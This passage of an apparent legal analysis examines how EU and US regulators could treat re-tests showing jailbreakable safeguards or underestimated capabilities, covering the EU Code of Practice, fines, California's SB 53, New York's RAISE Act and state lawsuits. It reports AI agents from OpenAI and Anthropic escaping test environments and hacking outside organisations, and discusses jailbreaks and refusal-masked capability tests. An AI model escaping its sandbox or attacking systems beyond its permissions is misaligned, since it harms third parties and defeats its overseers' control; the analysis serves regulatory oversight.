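| The model scores higher with elicitation methods that were available to the developer | Appendix 3.2 | (a), evaluation, and (b), assessing risk |
| The developer's capability test counted refusals as inability | Appendices 3.2 and 3.4 | (a), evaluation |
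| The developer left too little room for error | Measure 4.1 | (b), assessing and mitigating risk |
| The developer did not report the risk both with safeguards and with the model fully elicited | Measure 7.3 | Evidence on (a) and (b) |
| The developer knew of a serious finding but did not update its report | Measure 7.6 | (b), assessing risk |

The last column is an interpretation, since the Code doesn't assign each provision to one of the four duties.

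A capability finding can also mean that weak safeguards breach the developer's duties. If a model is well below the capability threshold, the developer may have complied even if the model's refusals are easy to bypass, because bypassing them creates little risk. If a better test puts the model above the threshold, the developer has released it without the safeguards that its own safety framework should require at that level. The developer may then have breached both the evaluation duty and the mitigation duty, even if nobody has tried to jailbreak the product.

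The dangerous help must also relate to a systemic risk. The Code names four that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. GAO obtained plans from four chatbots for conventional attacks, which are not among these four. A European regulator with the same result would first have to show that the developer should have identified help with conventional attacks as a systemic risk too.

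### The safety margin

Measure 4.1 requires developers to define risk levels in terms of measurable capabilities, and to leave a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for under-elicitation and for people getting past the safeguards. It is unrelated to the classifier margin in Fable 5's filters.

In a hypothetical example, the threshold is 60 points. The developer measures 45, and the regulator later measures 64 using methods that were available at release. If the developer had allowed a 20-point margin, it would have treated the model as scoring 65 and added safeguards. The regulator would still have found under-elicitation, but the 20-point margin would have covered the 19-point error.

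If the developer had allowed only ten points, it would have treated the model as a 55 and released it without those safeguards. The regulator could then argue that the margin was too small. Its case would be stronger if earlier re-tests of the company's models had also come out 15 or 20 points higher, because the Code lists the past accuracy of similar assessments among the things to consider. A developer that left no margin would have breached the measure even if its score later proved correct. In practice, the margin might not be expressed in points, since the Code also accepts qualitative estimates of risk.

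For safeguards, the margin means a release shouldn't depend on filters never failing. A developer could instead show that it would fix a bypass before the risk became unacceptable, as in the simulation by Clymer and colleagues.

This measure helps a regulator that has jailbroken a model but can't yet assess its full capability. If the developer's records show that it allowed for neither kind of error, the regulator can establish a breach before working out which error occurred.

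### What the developer has to report and update

Developers who follow the Code must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Measure 7.3 requires the report to compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when the model is fully elicited. The final Code kept this comparison from the draft.

The report must also describe how the developer elicited the model's capabilities and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the model had refused 30% of the tasks, five samples would include at least one refusal about 83% of the time. The AI Office could therefore often spot refusals before running its own tests, and it can ask for more samples.

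Measure 7.2 also requires developers to describe foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. If a developer wrote that its case depended on nobody finding a universal jailbreak within a week, a regulator that found one in a day could judge that case against a clear benchmark the developer had chosen.

Under Measure 7.6, developers must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined those reasons. These grounds include incidents, near misses and major improvements in evaluation methods. If a regulator's higher score comes from a tool invented after release, the developer may have done nothing wrong at launch but could still have to reassess the model. Ignoring the finding would be a separate breach, which the regulator could prove without settling whether the original test was careless.

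One capability finding can affect several models. The Code lets developers skip some of the work for a model that is as safe as, or safer than, one they have already assessed. If a re-test shows that the earlier model's risks are unacceptable, the developer has six months to find another suitable comparison or do the work it skipped.

### Developers who have not signed the Code

The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* notes that most of the relevant developers have signed it. Under Article 55(2), signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until an official European standard exists. Developers that have not signed must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

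In the recitals to the 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council describe codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and granting no presumption of conformity. A signatory that followed Appendix 3.2 of the Code could therefore still breach Article 55. Departing from the Code does not in itself infringe the Act, so the Commission has to base its case on Article 55 and use the Code as evidence of what good practice required.

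A developer that has not signed could, for example, show that it ruled out a dangerous capability without a helpful-only model. It could count every refusal as a correct answer, as OpenAI did in one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, and show that the score still fell below the threshold. But it couldn't argue that it didn't need to test the model thoroughly or attack its safeguards, because Article 55 itself requires state-of-the-art evaluation and adversarial testing. It could more easily dispute the safety margin, because Article 55 doesn't mention one and the Commission would have to derive that requirement from the general duty to assess and mitigate risk.

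### Access to the model and the right to reply

The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds on which the AI Office may evaluate a model. The office can check whether a developer has complied with the Act if the information it has already requested is insufficient, or investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Before requesting access to the model, the office may ask the developer about its internal testing and safeguards. The answers could show that a low capability score came from a model that was still refusing requests.

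The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires that any access the Commission requests suit the purpose of the evaluation. A test of safeguards therefore needs the deployed system, and a test of capability needs a helpful-only version or the weights. The regulation allows access to the weights and to anything the developer's own employees can use, which would include an existing helpful-only version. With the weights, the Commission could also train out the refusals itself.

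The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging of the Commission's access. This stops the developer from watching the test, but it could distort a test of safeguards. If the developer's monitoring depends on those logs, the testers would not be attacking the complete deployed system.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can see the documents mentioned in the findings, subject to redactions, and outside experts acting for it can normally see the whole file. This lets it check whether the regulator used a later version of the model, allowed more attempts or graded the answers more leniently. The developer can ask for an extension, since 21 days may be too short to repeat the tests. Under the Code, at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate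 for most evaluations.

### Fixing the problem

The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Its preferred first step is still a technical discussion with the developer. If that isn't enough, the European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of measure that it may request:

- (a) steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 of the Act;
- (b) measures to mitigate a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the EU;
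- (c) restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

Point (a) doesn't cover Article 55, so the Commission can't use it to make a developer repeat a poor capability test. Suppose the developer measured 45, the regulator measured 56 and the threshold was 60. The developer tested the model badly, but the result may not raise enough concern to justify measures under (b) either. The Commission could try to persuade the developer to improve its tests or pursue a fine.

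A bypass alone may not justify measures under (b), because its danger depends on what the model can do. If the developer has reported a dangerous capability, the Commission can combine that report with its own evidence that the safeguards fail. If the developer has reported that the model is harmless, the Commission has to show that the jailbroken answers are dangerous or measure the capability directly. It also can't rely only on a jailbreak reported on social media, since (b) requires the Commission's own evaluation.

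The appropriate remedy also depends on the cause. If the safeguards on a privately hosted model were weak, better filters or account checks may be enough. If the developer missed the capability altogether, it may have no suitable safeguards ready, and the Commission would have a stronger case for restricting the model while the developer builds them. Withdrawing an open-weight model would achieve less, because it would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

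The developer may offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make them binding before closing the matter. This works well for a finding that safeguards can be bypassed, because the developer can promise to fix them and the Commission can test the fix. A promise to test future models better would fit less easily, because the provision refers to measures that address a systemic risk.

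The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence supports the finding at first sight, before a full investigation. A quick bypass that produced clearly dangerous help could be enough to suggest that the safeguards breached Article 55, even if the Commission did not yet know whether the developer had also misjudged the model. An alarming capability would not be enough without a suspected infringement.

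### Intent, negligence and fines

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so a successful jailbreak cannot justify a fine by itself.

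Article 101 doesn't define negligence, but the evidence for it would differ between the two findings. For weak safeguards, the regulator would look at whether the jailbreak was already public, whether the developer had tested against similar attacks and how it had responded to earlier warnings. For a misjudged capability, the regulator would look at whether the developer had ignored refusals in its transcripts, withheld tools that attackers would have had or allowed too little computing time. Negligence would be much harder to show if the regulator's result depended on methods that didn't exist at release.

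To prove intent, the regulator would need evidence of what people at the company knew. If staff had obtained a score of 64 from a helpful-only model and the company had reported only the 45 from a version that refused, the regulator could argue that the company had concealed the capability. If staff never tested the helpful-only model, the company may have been negligent, but it had no higher score to conceal.

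A wrong capability score can lead to a second infringement if the developer repeats it in reply to a formal request for information. The Commission can fine a company for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Bypassed safeguards would raise the same issue only if the developer had made a false or misleading statement about them, such as claiming that they had passed a test that nobody ran.

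When it sets a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as any commitments the developer made under the Code. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### A new rule about safeguards

One part of the 2026 amendments makes weak safeguards central to the infringement. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

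The ban covers systems designed for this purpose. It also covers other systems if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under the recitals, the ban should not stop developers from building the underlying technical capability. A regulator therefore has to show that the output was foreseeable, that others could reproduce it and that the safeguards were inadequate, but not that the developer underestimated what the model could do.

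Even here, a single bypass may not be enough. Testers may be unable to reproduce it, and the recitals accept safeguards that sufficiently reduce the likelihood of such output without eliminating it. Developers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report to them, so a slow response to a known bypass could count against a company even if its original safeguards were reasonable.

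### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first major cases under its new powers may concern a different kind of failure. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents left test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

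The Commission asked both companies for information in October. As of 6 December, a spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January.

The companies could argue that the Act doesn't apply to these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release, and Article 2(8) also excludes them from the Act's scope, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers tests of this kind. However, Article 55(1)(b) expressly covers risks from a model's development, and Stanciuc reports that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Much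 may depend on whether the models were already on the EU market. The companies' argument would be much weaker in a re-test of a released model.

No published EU decision appears to have depended on whether a developer had weak safeguards or had misjudged a capability. The planned investigations could raise a related question, because an agent can escape a test environment if the company underestimated its hacking ability or if the barriers around it were poor. The Code also addresses these failures separately. Appendix 3.2 covers how well the company measured the agent's abilities, while Appendix 4.4 requires measures such as sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to stop models from copying themselves out of the company's control.

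## Which duty was breached under United States law

US state laws require less of the developers of the most capable models than EU law does. California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and be truthful about risk. Neither state sets its own standard for how thoroughly a developer must test a model or how hard the model's safeguards must be to bypass. A bad re-test result is therefore not a violation in itself, but it can be evidence that the developer failed to follow its framework or made a false statement.

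### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces the text. The law covers "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

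A large developer's framework must describe how it approaches ten subjects. Four of them matter most for a re-test:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses them;
- the mitigations it applies in response to those assessments;
- how it reviews the assessments, and whether the mitigations are adequate, before deciding to release a model;
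- its use of third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations.

The law lets developers decide what to promise. A company can promise to measure capability on a helpful-only model or leave the subject out, but breaking a promise it has published is a violation. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier draft would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, to hire independent auditors every year to check whether they had followed their own rules. The legislature dropped both requirements.

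With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It can do this in a system card.

SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and bars large developers from making them about whether they follow their frameworks. The law makes an exception for a statement if the developer acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it at the time. This exception covers only statements, so a large developer that fails to follow its framework can be penalized even if it acted in good faith.

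The exception protects honest mistakes about capability. Suppose a developer follows its framework, measures 45 on a helpful-only model against a threshold of 60, and reports that the model is below the threshold. A regulator later measures 64. The developer has probably broken no rule in California, because it followed its framework and had reasonable grounds for its statement, though it may have breached its evaluation duty under EU law if better methods were available at release. If it repeats the claim after seeing the regulator's result, the claim will be much harder to defend as reasonable.

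A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, depending on severity, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. The maximum is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, so one that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law without facing a penalty under that clause. The law also doesn't provide for withdrawing a model from the market.

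The law also doesn't give any state body the right to test a model, so the attorney general would have to rely on other people's re-tests, subpoenas and employees. It protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report violations to the attorney general. These employees may be the best source on whether a supposedly helpful-only model was still refusing requests.

### Which dangers the law covers

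The frameworks need to cover only catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

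This definition leaves out many alarming jailbreaks. The conventional attack plans from GAO's tests would probably not count. Nor, perhaps, would an attack in which a hacker uses a jailbroken chatbot but directs each step, though a jailbroken agent that attacks a network by itself could qualify. Amazon's result with Fable 5 would alone be weak evidence of a catastrophic risk under this definition, because by Moussouris's account it took several manual steps.

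The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, but only if the source is not another foundation model. A developer can therefore point to a textbook but not to a rival's chatbot. This avoids a weakness in Anthropic's draft severity scale, under which each company could excuse its own model by pointing to another company's. It is less clear whether facts scattered across a library are "substantially similar" to a plan that a chatbot assembles from them.

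### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Much of the amended text (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) matches SB 53 almost word for word, including the definition of catastrophic risk, ban on false statements and good-faith exception.

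| | California's SB 53 | New York's amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail" how the developer "handles" each subject |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe one has occurred |
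| Body that receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for the penalty | The attorney general | The attorney general |

A regulator's own jailbreak would not normally count as a critical safety incident in either state, because the definitions require actual harm or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls.

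The words "in detail" could matter most in a re-test, because a more detailed framework contains more promises that can be tested. New York's new office can also write rules, including ones that require further reports or make developers send it their frameworks. The office can impose penalties itself only over a separate disclosure filing, which covers ownership and contact details rather than safety.

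The amendments greatly reduced the Act's penalties. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026) reproduces the earlier provisions, which set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and included the power to seek a court order against the developer. The amended section on violations provides only for smaller penalties.

### A specific promise and a vague one

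Suppose a company promises in its framework to measure biological capability on a helpful-only model. It instead tests the public version, which refuses 30 of 100 tasks, and reports a score of 40, below the threshold of 60. A regulator then jailbreaks the model and measures a score of 62.

In California, the attorney general could prove a violation with two documents, the framework and the test transcripts. The regulator's score would be a good reason to demand the transcripts, but the case wouldn't depend on it, because the company would have broken its framework even if a proper test had also put the model below 60. If its system card said it had tested the model as the framework required, that would be a false statement too. The company could claim good faith, perhaps because someone had loaded the wrong version, but anyone who read the transcripts should have noticed 30 refusals.

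New York's attorney general could bring the same case over conduct after 1 January 2027. If a court treated the broken promise and the false statement as separate violations, the maximum penalty would be $2 million in California. In New York, it would be $4 million if the second violation counted as "subsequent" and $2 million if it did not.

A second company promises only "reasonable" safeguards, and the regulator's testers bypass them in six hours. The attorney general has to prove that the safeguards were unreasonable, which requires evidence about how dangerous the model is, how skilled the testers were, whether the jailbreak was already public and how long comparable systems take to bypass. The company would point out that expert testers eventually bypass nearly every system. The attorney general would have a much stronger case if the bypass had taken ten minutes with a published technique.

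In New York, the attorney general could also argue that a framework promising little more than "reasonable" safeguards doesn't describe mitigations "in detail". Failing to publish a compliant framework is a violation in both states, but the argument is weaker in California, where the law is worded more loosely.

The first case is easier to prove because it depends on what the company did rather than on how good its safeguards were. The difference comes from the wording of the promise, not from whether it concerns capability or safeguards. If the second company had promised that its filters would withstand 100 hours of expert attack, the six-hour bypass would be strong evidence of a breach, provided the testers were the kind of experts the company had in mind. The state would then find it harder to prove a case against a company that had promised only "appropriate" capability tests.

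This gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A company that commits to demanding tests and skips one is easier to penalise than a company that never committed to any. The attorney general can partly address this by checking whether a company followed its own procedures. Both laws require the framework to describe how the company reviews, before release, whether its mitigations are adequate. If a company with a vague framework promised a review and never held one, the state could prove that without arguing about what "reasonable" means.

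The first public accusation under SB 53 was also that a company had broken its own safety commitments. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had made this claim against OpenAI over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the accusation and said it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 and similar laws.

### Claims that a product is safe

State consumer-protection laws ban unfair and deceptive business practices in general, so they can apply to safety claims that SB 53 doesn't cover. They have no computing threshold and are not limited to catastrophic risk. Whether a company violated them usually depends on what it told the public and whether that was likely to mislead.

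On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that harmful products were safe. The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and help with suicide and violence. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the core allegation is that OpenAI marketed its products as safe while speeding up the safety tests.

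The states still have to prove these allegations. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It conceded that no system can be perfect, pointed to parental controls and break reminders, and said it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The allegations may all date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous.

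The complaints point out that some of ChatGPT's guardrails are easy to circumvent, so a successful jailbreak could support them. But most of their claims concern harm to ordinary users, and a jailbreak would not be the best evidence for those. Dangerous medical advice given to someone who simply asks for it contradicts a claim of safety more directly than an answer an expert extracts after six hours. A jailbreak would matter more if the company had said that teenagers couldn't get past its age protections and the testers did so with a trick that a teenager could easily find.

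A finding that a company misjudged its model's capability fits these laws less well. Few people choose a chatbot because its system card rates it below a biological threshold, so the company could argue that an error in that rating misled no consumer. The finding would be more useful if the company had advertised thorough testing and its records showed that it had treated the model's refusals as evidence of inability.

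Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want court orders to change how ChatGPT operates, as well as civil penalties and damages. Florida, which sued in June, wants a court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to the privacy group EPIC.

California brought its own case on 16 November over the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure, closely monitored environments but failed to follow its internal policies. That resembles a case under SB 53, but the complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law instead. One advantage of using those laws may be the remedies. Xinhua's *California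 sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking binding orders, restitution and the surrender of profits, along with $2,500 per violation from each defendant. In August, OpenAI had acknowledged that its models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, and said it was adding more isolated test environments and more monitoring.

The complaint also criticises OpenAI for removing safeguards from models during experiments. Developers often have to do this to measure capability, and may even have promised to do it in their frameworks. California's stronger point is that a model without safeguards needs a secure place to run.

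### Federal pre-emption and voluntary testing

Federal law can override state law, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. An executive order directs federal agencies and can't cancel a state statute by itself. Overriding a state statute normally takes an Act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised. In July 2026 a California lawyer writing on terms.law (2026) still regarded state legislatures as the main venue for AI law, noting that Anthropic and OpenAI were spending to shape state laws rather than stop them. No federal statute appears to have displaced either Act since.

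A separate executive order from June 2026 provides for voluntary federal testing of leading models. These tests can show whether a model's safeguards can be bypassed, what the model can do, or both, depending on which version the developer supplies. The results could be strong evidence, especially if the testers, unlike outside evaluators, have classified knowledge of weapons.

Re-tests can't establish a breach of the order, because the scheme is voluntary and a poor result violates no duty under it. Testers also can't require a company to provide a helpful-only model, so they may only be able to show that the safeguards can be bypassed. A company's refusal to take part proves nothing about its model. To force a company to act, the government needs some other power, such as the export controls it used against Fable 5.

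State law can make part of this voluntary arrangement binding. If a large developer's framework promises that federal testers will examine every model before release, skipping the test violates the framework. If the developer publicly cites a favourable federal result, that statement is subject to the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. If federal testers privately tell the developer that its capability score is too low, it can no longer easily claim good faith when it repeats that score.

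A developer whose model does well in a federal test must still comply with state law. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant if they signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or the EU's Code of Practice. SB 53 allows something similar only for incident reports, and only if the state has first approved the federal rules as equivalent. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a company might be able to leave test results out of its public report in California if its testing agreement barred it from publishing them. New York's Act has no such exception, though both states let developers redact what national security or federal law requires them to keep secret.
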